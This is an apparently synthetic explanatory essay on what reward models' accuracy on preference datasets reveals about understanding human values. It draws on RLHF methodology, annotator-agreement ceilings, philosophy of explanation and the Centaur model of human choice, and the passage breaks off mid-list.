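# What Accuracy on Preference Datasets Shows About Whether a Model Understands Human Values

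## What does accuracy on a preference dataset measure?

A preference dataset contains prompts, each with two or more responses and a label showing which one a judge preferred. AI developers use these datasets to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to responses people prefer. They then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and call the language model the policy.

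Developers test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of its training. The model's accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the judge chose. On some public test sets, the best reward models now exceed 95%.

A model may predict people's preferences accurately because it has learned why they prefer what they do, or because it has picked up something else in the text that goes along with their choices. Accuracy alone doesn't show which. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) describes the usual account of RLHF, in which training on preferences encodes "human values" into the scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) makes a narrower claim about InstructGPT, the OpenAI model trained this way. It says that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly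 the labelers and researchers who worked on it. Even this claim leaves open whether the model learned the reasons for those preferences.

### Where the labels come from

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to infer what the user wanted and also weigh truthfulness and possible harm.

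Later datasets have more elaborate procedures. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected judgments on about 40,000 pairs of responses written by 17 language models. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained their choice in a sentence or two. The researchers kept the three ratings closest together, discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them into one label. Pairs that averaged out to a tie stayed in the public release, but the researchers did not train reward models on them.

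Other labels come from different sources. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type their own prompts and choose between two anonymous models' answers. Some datasets use a language model as the judge. *RewardBench*, a widely used test set, contains pairs in which one response has a bug or a false statement, so there is a checkable reason to prefer the other. A "preference" label can therefore record a contractor's guess about what a stranger wants, a user's own choice, or a fact such as which program has a bug.

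### How a reward model learns from them

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 about paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The assumption is that the chance of a judge preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

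Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero.

To fit the model, developers start from a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust it to minimise the loss

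L = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response the judge preferred, y_l is the other one, and the average runs over all comparisons in the dataset. Suppose the model gives A a lead of one point. If the judge chose A, the comparison adds 0.31 to the sum behind that average; if the judge chose B, it adds 1.31. Training pushes the scores towards whatever makes the observed labels most probable. Only the prompt, the two responses and the label enter the calculation, so any property of the text that helps to predict the label will lower the loss, whether or not anyone preferred the response for it.

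*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states a further assumption behind this practice, that each label is a random draw from a population. If 70% of people would prefer A, the label will favour A 70% of the time, and the model should ideally score A higher than B by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. On this view, a reward model estimates how opinion is divided, and a single label that disagrees with the majority is not a mistake.

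A generative reward model, by contrast, writes out an assessment before it names the better response or gives a score. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds on their data. The generative models did somewhat better on RM-Bench, a standard test, scoring 84.2% against 82.4%, but used more than a hundred times as much computation per judgment. Developers often train generative models mainly on whether the final verdict matches the label, rather than on the assessment that appears to explain it. Chen, Huang and colleagues warn in *RightDiff* (2026) that such training can produce "a correct preference on the wrong evaluation basis".

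### What the count keeps and what it drops

In Ai2's *RewardBench*, accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Random guessing would score 50%. The order of the two responses can sway generative models, so *LegalRewardBench* (2026) runs every pair in both orders and averages the results. Some newer tests are harder, such as *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which mostly sets one correct response against three wrong ones, so that random guessing would score 25%. A model that won each separate comparison 90% of the time would win all three only 73% of the time, if its errors were independent.

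High accuracy on held-out comparisons shows that a model has found regularities that predict the labels on new comparisons of the same kind, since it cannot have memorised the answers. These regularities can also predict the labels of people whose judgments were not in the training data. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group, compared with 72.4% on labelers whose judgments were in the training data, so most of what the models had learned applied to both. But one company had recruited all of these labelers for one project, so the experiment is weak evidence about anyone else.

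Accuracy doesn't measure how strong a preference is or the reasons for it. A response that three judges found much better counts the same as one they found slightly better, and the model gets the same credit whether it scores the preferred response higher by 0.01 or by five. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained on graded labels made weaker predictions where the preference was slight, but accuracy doesn't capture this gain in calibration. The judges' written justifications in HelpSteer3-Preference don't affect the score either, and a model that chose the right response for its bullet points does as well as one that chose it for its facts.

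Overall accuracy also doesn't show which comparisons a model got wrong. RM-Bench has easy pairs, in which the better response is also longer or more heavily formatted, and hard pairs, in which the worse response has those advantages. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists results for two older reward models with almost the same overall accuracy, 71.0% and 71.3%. The first scored 92.4% on easy pairs but 45.5% on hard pairs, which is worse than chance. The second scored 83.9% on easy pairs and 56.9% on hard pairs.

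### The ceiling set by disagreement

A model can't reliably predict a label that another judge would have reversed. Judges often disagree, and a single judge may choose differently on a second look. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) give a figure of about 63% for an early Anthropic dataset. They also examined MultiPref, where several people judged each pair of responses, and found judges on opposite sides in 45.6% of the pairs. Agreement depends heavily on what is being judged. When the question was which response was less harmful, all the judges gave consistent answers in 87% of cases.

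An agreement rate implies a limit on accuracy, though only with an assumption about how the disagreement arises. Suppose every pair has one right answer, and each judge independently finds it with probability q. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 72.6% then gives q ≈ 0.84, so even a perfect model would match an individual judge's label only about 84% of the time. *TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for AI travel planning, applies the version of this formula for three possible verdicts. Its judges agreed with one another 71.7% of the time, which also puts the limit near 84%. Correcting for the judges' own errors raises the automatic scorer's agreement with people from 60.3% to 68.9%.

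But disagreement may not be spread evenly across pairs. Suppose instead that people are unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 55%. Two judges would again agree about 72.6% of the time, but the best possible accuracy would now also be about 72.6%, because no model can do better than chance on the evenly split pairs. The agreement rate alone therefore shows only that the best possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%. The InstructGPT reward models, at 72.4%, could have been close to the best possible accuracy or more than ten points below it. Finding out would require repeated judgments of the same pairs.

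Developers can raise the ceiling on accuracy by pooling judges and discarding contested pairs. HelpSteer3-Preference has a weighted kappa of 0.890 after filtering. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1, and the weighted form penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the figure partly to the filtering and strict recruitment. But filtering removes the pairs on which people differ most, so accuracy on the remaining pairs doesn't show how a model would judge the ones removed.

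High agreement doesn't prove good judgment either, because judges can share a bias. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) had AI models judge whether an article supported its summary. Two of the models agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, and Gehrmann infers that the two models rely on similar features in the text. If human raters all favor long answers, they agree more often, which makes their labels easier to predict and raises the highest achievable accuracy without making the labels a better guide to quality.

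### What current models score

The table compares the strongest model from Liu and colleagues, an eight-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model, with *Skill-RM* (2026), a newer system that uses a general language model as the judge.

| Test set | What the label records | Chance | Liu and colleagues | *Skill-RM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Better response in chat, safety and reasoning | 50% | 97.8% | – |
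| RM-Bench | Sound response against a flawed one, in varying styles | 50% | 96.0% | 91.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly one correct response among four | 25% | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| JudgeBench | Correct against incorrect answers to hard questions | 50% | 83.4% | 82.1% |
| PPE human preference | Votes by Chatbot Arena users | 50% | 79.8% | – |

The lowest score in the table is on the only test built from ordinary people's votes. Part of the shortfall is probably because each label is one person's choice, which limits how accurate any model can be. But noisy labels can't explain every low score. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), where the task is to predict what a particular user would prefer, the best model scored below 76% in every domain, although near-perfect accuracy is attainable. Malik and colleagues say a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF, which is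 the use developers have in mind.

### Two models with nearly the same score

A hypothetical case shows how little we can sometimes infer from a model's accuracy score about what it has learned. Suppose the judges try to choose the more factual answer in each pair and make errors at rate e. The more factual answer is also the longer one in a share c of the pairs, and the judges' errors are independent of length.

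One reward model tracks factual accuracy perfectly. It matches the label whenever the judge did not err, so it scores 1 − e. Another model tracks only length. It matches the label when the longer answer is the more factual one and the judge was right, and also when the longer answer is the less factual one and the judge was wrong. Its score is

c(1 − e) + (1 − c)e

With c = 0.95 and e = 0.25, the factual model scores 75% and the length model 72.5%. That error rate is plausible, because two judges who each err independently a quarter of the time agree on 62.5% of pairs, which is about the agreement rate for the Anthropic dataset. The gap between the two models is always (1 − c)(1 − 2e), so it shrinks as the labels get noisier. But even with perfect judges (e = 0), when the factual model scores 100%, the length model scores 95% without any information about facts. Most developers would consider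 that a good score.

The comparison also makes the test look more informative than it is, because it assumes that a perfect factual model is available for reference. A third model that judges by factual accuracy but errs at random on one pair in 20 would score 72.5% with the noisy judges and 95% with the perfect ones, the same as the length model. Yet when the more factual answer is the shorter one, the third model still picks it 19 times out of 20, while the length model never does.

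Real test sets have contained cues of this sort. Wang and colleagues point out that in some of RewardBench's mathematics problems, the preferred solutions put the final answer in a box and the rejected ones put it after a heading, so a model could choose correctly without checking any mathematics. Test builders can guard against a cue once they suspect it. Frick and colleagues ran a baseline that chose between correct and incorrect answers by length alone. It got 46%, slightly worse than guessing, so length doesn't explain high scores on those pairs. This result doesn't rule out cues that nobody has thought to check, and Yang cautions that models that score 95% on RewardBench may still carry unknown biases from spurious correlations in their training data.

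A model that understands what people care about can therefore get the same accuracy on the same labels as a model that has only learned something correlated with it. What evidence could distinguish the two?

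## Is predicting well a kind of understanding?

The factual model and the length model predict the same labels about equally well. To say that one understands something the other doesn't, we need some idea of what understanding adds to prediction. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1940s, mostly with examples from weather, medicine and physics, and economists have had a similar argument about their own models.

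### Hempel's symmetry thesis

The philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), held that explaining an event and predicting it take the same kind of argument. To explain an event, one deduces it from general laws and facts about the particular case. One of his examples comes from John Dewey, who was washing dishes and had stood some hot glasses upside down on a plate. Dewey saw soap bubbles swell from under the rims and then shrink back. The glasses had trapped cool air, which expanded as the hot glass warmed it and contracted as the glass cooled. Anyone who knew these facts and the gas laws would have expected the bubbles, and Hempel thought an explanation helps us understand why something happened by showing that it was to be expected.

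Hempel divided this symmetry thesis into two claims, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. If the second claim were true, a very accurate reward model would already have most of what it takes to explain people's preferences. But Hempel defended only the first and left the second open. His example of the difficulty was Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles. A doctor who sees them can predict a fever but wouldn't say that they explain it. Hempel thought this might not be a real counterexample, because a small local dose of the virus might produce the spots without the disease, in which case it isn't a law that measles always follows them.

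He also considered an objection from Israel Scheffler about predictions that don't rest on a law. A long record of tests on metals gives good grounds for expecting the next wire's resistance to rise as it gets hotter, but the record doesn't explain why it rises. A reward model that predicts the next comparison from tens of thousands of labelled ones is in a similar position.

### Predictions that don't explain

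Wesley Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, collected the counterexamples that philosophers now usually cite. In one, the reading on a barometer drops sharply and a storm follows. If this always happens, the storm follows logically from the reading and the law linking them, as Hempel required, but the reading doesn't explain the storm, because a change in the atmosphere causes both. Two effects of a common cause can therefore predict each other perfectly even though neither explains the other. Length could likewise predict judges' choices without explaining them, if more capable language models write answers that are both longer and more accurate.

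Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example shows that explanation can run in only one direction even when deduction runs in both. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. Given the sun's angle, one can use the same true law to deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. The height causes the shadow's length and explains it, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, a judge's choice may be good evidence that an answer is accurate, but it didn't make the answer accurate.

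The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts another of Salmon's cases, in which a man takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. No man who takes the pills gets pregnant, so the prediction is reliable, but the pills don't cause this. Salmon commented that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

Salmon's example of the tides is closer to what one might hope for from a good reward model. Long before Newton, sailors predicted the tides from the position and phase of the moon. Unlike the barometer, the moon does cause what it is used to predict. Salmon still denies that the sailors could explain the tides, because they knew of no causal connection. With Newton's theory, we can work out that the moon's effect on the tides would fall to about an eighth if it were twice as far away, which the sailors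 could not have done from a table of past tides. A reward model might likewise respond to a feature that people really care about and still be no guide to how their preferences would change in other circumstances.

Hempel did defend the claim that explanations could have served as predictions, but that claim has critics too. Michael Scriven pointed out that only syphilis causes paresis, a brain disease, but few people with syphilis develop it. So syphilis seems to explain a patient's paresis, even though nobody would have predicted it. Hempel replied that syphilis can't be the whole explanation, or we could explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes by saying he had bought a ticket. I think the exchange is useful for thinking about preferences, whoever is right.

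Knowing some of a person's reasons can help us make sense of a choice after they make it, even if we couldn't have predicted it. So a model could understand many of the reasons behind people's preferences and still score below a model that relies on a cue that happens to correlate with those preferences.

### Explaining as answering what-if questions

Salmon at first tried to deal with the barometer by statistics. Once we know the air pressure, the reading doesn't help us predict a storm, so he left it out of the explanation. But James Woodward points out in *Explanation* that the same pattern of probabilities would appear if barometer readings changed the air pressure and the pressure then caused storms. We could tell these possibilities apart by moving the needle by hand, but not by collecting more observations of the same kind.

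Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, holds that explaining an outcome means saying how it would change if we intervened on the conditions we cite. Forcing a barometer's needle down doesn't bring on a storm, so the needle's fall doesn't explain the storm. Lengthening a pole lengthens its shadow, but moving the light to lengthen the shadow doesn't change the pole, so the pole's length helps explain the shadow's and not the reverse.

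An intervention is a change to one thing that can affect the outcome only through that thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for an intervention I on a variable X, made to find out whether X affects Y:

1. I alone fixes the value of X, so that X's usual causes no longer influence it.
2. I has no effect on Y by a route that bypasses X. Giving patients a pill fails this condition if the mere fact of treatment makes them feel better.
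3. Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X. An experimenter who sets the needle low whenever she sees the pressure fall breaks this condition.
4. I leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

The definition uses the concept of a cause, so it can't explain causation in non-causal terms. Woodward accepts this but replies that one can check whether a change to X was an intervention without already knowing whether X affects Y, and that is all an experimenter needs.

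A small calculation, adapted from one in the encyclopedia, shows why data alone may not be enough. Let k be how much the writer of an answer knows, n the answer's length, and r the rating a judge gives it. Suppose that

n = 2k + u and r = k + 0.5n + v

where u and v stand for everything else that affects length and rating. Here judges reward length for its own sake. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

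r = 2k + w, where w = 0.5u + v

We can read this last equation as a rival theory, in which length has no effect on ratings and some unmeasured factor influences both. The two theories fit exactly the same observations of k, n and r. But if someone pads an answer by ten units of length, the rating rises by five under the original theory and does not change under the rival.

Woodward requires an explanatory generalisation to keep holding under at least some interventions. It doesn't have to be a law of nature, which nobody has found for human preferences. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a formula that relates a plant's height to the water and fertiliser it receives. The formula is far from a law, but it explains the plant's height if it correctly predicts what more water would do. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" explains nothing, because putting another coin in the pocket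 wouldn't turn it into a dime. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, extends the account to the mind. In this view, psychologists explain people's behaviour by specifying how it would have differed if their psychological states, among other factors, had been different.

### What someone who knows why could get right

Suppose a woman who takes medicine for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Answer A warns her that ibuprofen can raise her blood pressure and suggests that she ask a pharmacist about alternatives. Answer B, which is half as long, says that ibuprofen is fine for a few days. She prefers A because the warning concerns her safety, and she doesn't care about length. Someone who knows her reason and someone who bets on the longer answer both predict her choice, but their predictions would differ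 if only the shorter answer contained the warning.

| What changes | What she would prefer | What a length rule predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A gives the warning in one sentence and is now shorter than B | A | B |
| B gains so many general remarks about knees that it is longer than A | A | B |
| A swaps the warning for general remarks of the same length | Neither in particular | A |
| B gives the same warning, but is still shorter than A | Neither in particular | A |
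| She takes no medicine and has normal blood pressure, and says so | B | A |
| A adds a second warning that applies to her | A | A |

Most of these changes are to the answers, and one is to the woman's circumstances. Knowing why she chose A includes knowing when her reason would no longer apply and what wouldn't matter, such as the padding in B.

A reward model doesn't need to generate text for this test, because its scores for the altered answers are its predictions. However, rewriting an answer seldom changes only one thing, so the edit may not be a true intervention, and counterfactual tests of reward models have to account for this.

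### Understanding why as a set of abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills proposes a similar standard in *Understanding Why* (2016). She argues that a person who understands why something is so can follow someone else's explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reason and supply the reason when given the conclusion, both in the original case and in similar ones.

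A student may know that plagiarism is wrong because a teacher told her. She may even know why, if the teacher added that plagiarism is a form of stealing. But she doesn't yet understand why it is wrong, in Hills's sense, if she can't work out what to say about another student who copies an essay with the author's permission. She would have to see that the permission weakens the charge of stealing, and that any remaining wrong must lie elsewhere, perhaps in deceiving the examiner.

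A reward model can do well on held-out comparisons without having this ability. Those comparisons are new cases, but they usually come from the same source as the training data, so the reason for a preference and whatever accompanies it still tend to appear together. Testing a model against Hills's standard requires cases where one appears without the other, like the essay copied with permission.

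Other philosophers doubt that what Hills describes is distinct from knowledge. Morita (2024) discusses arguments by Emily Sullivan and Xingming Hu that the abilities Hills describes don't separate understanding from knowledge. Sullivan argues that people already need those abilities to know any proposition. If she is right, the student who can only repeat the teacher's sentence doesn't properly know it either. Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, identifies moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. These disputes are largely about how understanding relates to knowledge, and they offer little support for crediting a model with understanding because it gets the verdicts right on familiar cases.

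Understanding also comes in degrees. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) gives the example of a child who says that the sun's gravity keeps the Earth in orbit. That may count as understanding in a primary school but not in a university seminar, where the standard of explanation is higher. Wei also compares people's understanding only with respect to a particular claim. By the same reasoning, a model might understand quite well why people prefer accurate medical advice but hardly understand why they find one joke funnier than another.

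### Judging a theory by its predictions

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions about the phenomena it is meant to cover, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. We can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that he works out the angles with complicated formulas, even though he doesn't. Every useful theory leaves out nearly everything about its subject, so none is fully realistic. A theory only needs to be realistic enough for its purpose, and we find out whether it is by testing its predictions. On this view, once we grant that a reward model predicts preferences, asking whether it "really" grasps them has no scientific use.

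But Friedman wanted economists to be able to predict the consequences of "any change in circumstances". That requires much more than accuracy on held-out comparisons, and it covers every row of the table above. A follower of Friedman could therefore drop the word "understanding" and still want to run all the same tests.

In the same year the economist Jacob Marschak showed, in *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction*, why a change in circumstances can defeat a regularity that has always held. He considered a firm that faces a tax. Here is a version with simple numbers. The firm has no costs, and to sell q units it must set a price of 10 − q. The government takes a tax of 2 on each unit, so the firm's profit is

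q(10 − q) − 2q = 8q − q²

The firm's owners can find the best output without knowing any of this. They can fit the curve 8q − q² to their records of past output and profit and see that profit is highest, at 16, when they make four units. Suppose the tax then rises to 4. The true curve becomes 6q − q², and the best output is three units, for a profit of 9. If the owners keep using the old curve, they will make four units and earn only 8. To work out the new curve before trying it, they have to know how the tax affects their profit.

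For Marschak, how much theory the firm needs beyond the fitted curve depends on what is going to change. As long as the tax stays the same, the curve is enough. Woodward connects this to his own account, in which the relationships economists call structural or autonomous are those that stay stable under the relevant interventions.

Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that people respond to the policy itself. Past data may show that employment rises with inflation, perhaps because firms mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in demand for their own goods, and expand. If a government then raised inflation permanently to create jobs, firms would come to expect it and stop making the mistake, and employment would no longer rise with inflation. Lucas concluded that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no guide to its value for choosing policies.

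Reward models are used in both of the situations Marschak distinguished. Developers who use one to rank answers like those in its training data, for people like the original judges, may need only the patterns it has fitted. But training a language model against its scores changes how the answers are produced, and those patterns may no longer hold.

### Dennett's predictable believers and Block's machine

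Daniel Dennett ties prediction even more closely to the mind. In *True Believers* (1981), he argues that to have beliefs just is to be a system whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" by taking the intentional stance. This means we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. We can expect a chess program to protect its queen, for instance, even if we know nothing about its circuits.

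The strategy gives us many predictions about people, and to some extent about chess programs, that we have no practical way of making otherwise. An obvious objection is that we could also credit a lectern with believing it is in the best possible place and wanting to stay there. Dennett answers that this would gain us nothing, because we could already predict that the lectern would stay put.

To apply Dennett's test to a reward model, we would suppose that the model knows what people value and see whether that supposition predicts its scores. The test therefore measures how well we can predict the model, which is different from how well the model predicts people's preferences. For the length model, the supposition would work on ordinary pairs but fail when we paired a long, false answer with a short, true one. So high accuracy on familiar pairs wouldn't be enough for Dennett either. But if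 the supposition kept working over a very wide range of cases, he would see no further fact about whether the model "really" understood.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known argument that understanding takes more than performing well. Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour of typing, all written down in advance by programmers. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thinks it would have the intelligence of a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers.

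Block's machine is a problem for using what-if questions to test understanding, as well as for Dennett's view. A large enough lookup table could contain the right answer about what the woman with the sore knee would prefer in every variation of her case. If Block is right, no set of correct answers guarantees understanding, because understanding also depends on how the system produces them.

Dennett's defenders can reply that nobody could build such a machine. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words there are 10⁶⁰ possible strings of 20 words, far more than there are atoms in the Earth, so anything that can answer open-ended questions must be doing something other than looking up whole replies. Block needs the machine to be possible only in principle, which is fair when the objection is to a definition of intelligence. The objection has much less force against tests of real models, but it does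 suggest that a test needs alterations the model hasn't seen. If a developer had trained the model on the same alterations, correct answers would show little.

### Understanding as compression

Another view that favours prediction treats understanding as compression. Wei describes understanding something as having a compact representation from which one can recover the relevant facts, whereas someone without understanding would need a long list of them. Philip Kitcher gives a related account of explanation, in which scientists explain by deriving as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible.

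The view fits reward models well. Apart from the choice of units, the training loss is the number of bits needed to record a judge's label for someone who already has the model's prediction. If the model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, recording that label takes 0.45 bits instead of one. On this view, improving a model's predictions is already a step towards understanding.

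But a rule can compress the labels very well even when it isn't the reason the judges preferred those answers. In the earlier example, where the longer answer was the more factual one in 95% of pairs and the judges made no errors, "the longer answer wins" would compress the labels to about 0.29 bits each, and the rule itself fits on one line. Woodward makes the general point with intelligence tests. If statisticians know how strongly each of ten tests correlates with a single common factor, they can derive all 45 correlations between pairs of tests from those ten numbers. It's doubtful that they learn anything from this about what causes the scores.

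A defender of compression can answer that the length rule looks good only because the data are so narrow. If the data included answers of every kind, including long false ones, a rule about accuracy would compress them better. I find this plausible for length.

It is less clear that appealing to economy works in general. In Newtonian mechanics, we can derive the planets' present positions from their future ones as economically as the other way round, and Woodward doubts that we could ever use economy to determine which derivation is explanatory.

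### Whether the model understands and whether people do

Whether a model understands something is a separate question from whether people can come to understand something by using it. A barometer understands nothing, yet it helped people understand the weather once they knew that it measured air pressure. But a model could answer every question about a person's preferences correctly while its users learned nothing about why those answers were right.

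Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to learning from a model is "link uncertainty", her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about, rather than the model's opacity. She compares machine learning models with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people with only a mild preference for similar neighbours end up in sharply divided neighbourhoods. Scientists can learn from a computer version of Schelling's model without knowing how the programmer wrote the code.

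Two of her examples show the difference. Doctors have plenty of evidence linking the appearance of a patch of skin to cancer, so a neural network that classifies photographs of skin can add to their understanding even if they can't follow how it works. Another network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its developers linked the result to a theory about hormones before birth, but the network might have been using grooming or the way people took their pictures. Without evidence to decide between these possibilities, its accuracy explains very little.

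To link a reward model's accuracy to understanding, we would need evidence that the features it uses are the ones people actually choose by. Better tools for inspecting the model could show which features it uses, but only evidence about people could show that they care about the same ones. A similar issue comes up with Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments.

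### A working criterion

From here on, a model has value understanding, in some area and to some degree, when it correctly answers what people would prefer if their reasons for a preference were changed or absent. Its answers, which can be scores, should change when those reasons change and stay the same when only something irrelevant changes. They should also be correct in cases its training didn't cover. The model doesn't have to be conscious, share the values or have views about whether they are good.

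Hills would find this standard too weak, because a model could meet it without being able to follow or give an explanation. Block would reject it as a definition, since his machine could meet it, though he could accept meeting it as evidence. Kitcher would object to giving interventions such a basic role, because he thinks our judgments about causes come from our explanations and not the reverse. Dennett could accept most of it, and Friedman could accept the tests while seeing no need to call the result understanding. Sliwa would say that knowing what people prefer falls short of knowing what is right. Her emphasis on experience also raises the possibility that a model could answer every question about what patients want and still lack something that a person learns from being seriously ill.

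## What have cognitive scientists learned from models that predict human choices?

Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of task. A model of how people choose between gambles, for example, can't predict how they learn which of two slot machines pays better. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented Centaur, a single model that predicts people's choices in both tasks and many others. Its critics mostly accept that it predicts well on the kinds of task it was trained on, but doubt that this explains much about why people choose as they do, which is also the open question about reward models.

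### How well Centaur predicts

Binz and colleagues built Psych-101, a dataset of about 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments. They wrote out each person's session as plain text, including the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and its result. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices, and called the resulting model Centaur. Only the participants' choices counted towards the training loss, so Centaur learned to give more probability to what people chose, much as a reward model does.

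The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. On the held-out participants, Centaur scored 0.44 and the specialised psychological models scored 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities of 64% and 57%. Centaur did better than the specialised model in every experiment but one, and it also did well on some tasks that were not in its training data.

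| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing among three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The "new story" test used the two-step task, in which people choose a spaceship, land on one of two planets and ask an alien for treasure. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets but kept the structure. Psych-101 had slot-machine tasks with two options or more than three, but none with three.

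The comparison is somewhat generous to Centaur. The researchers gave each specialised model one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could learn a person's habits from the earlier part of the session. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out that psychologists normally fit such models to each individual. In the three-machine test, the specialised model also used parameters fitted to a two-machine task, and its score of 0.98 was not much better than the 1.10 expected from guessing.

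### Using Centaur to improve a theory

Binz and colleagues argue that an accurate model can help psychologists find better theories, and give a worked example. In an earlier experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated them positively. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The original study considered three strategies: weight each rating by the expert's accuracy and add them up, count the positive ratings, or follow the most accurate expert who rates the two products differently.

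The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning language model, to explain the participants' choices. It proposed that people count the positive ratings and turn to the best expert only to break a tie. As a formal model, this did better than all three original strategies, but it still had an AIC of 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. (The AIC measures how badly a model fits, with a penalty for each adjustable parameter.)

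They then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was largest, a method called scientific regret minimisation. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a better expert. One participant, for instance, preferred a product that only the first and fourth experts liked to one that the second, third and fourth all liked. So the researchers replaced the tie-breaking rule with a blend of the two strategies. If x₁ to x₄ are the experts' ratings, each 1 or 0, a product's score is

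s(x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25x₃ + 0.125x₄) + (1 − s)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

where s, between 0 and 1, is how far the person relies on the best experts. The formula favours that participant's choice when s is above 0.8. It fits about as well as Centaur, with an AIC of 71.7, and unlike Centaur it is simple enough to read.

In this example, the researchers used Centaur to find choices their theory had missed, then worked out what those choices had in common. They concluded that people combine two rules of thumb instead of computing a weighted sum. But the new formula is also a weighted sum. With s = 0.8, the four experts get weights of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Someone who adds up all the ratings but trusts the best expert far more than the rest would make exactly the same choices. The result is evidence against the weights the original study assumed, but much weaker evidence against the idea that people compute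 a weighted sum.

### Did Centaur learn a shortcut?

People's successive choices tend to be related. Someone who has pressed the same key five times may well press it again, and a model can use this pattern to predict choices without information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur still predicted choices better than the specialised models after the task was removed altogether, but did worse on other tasks after the person's earlier choices were removed.

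Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text in three ways for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what the person saw, chose and won.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J.
- They deleted everything except the choices themselves.

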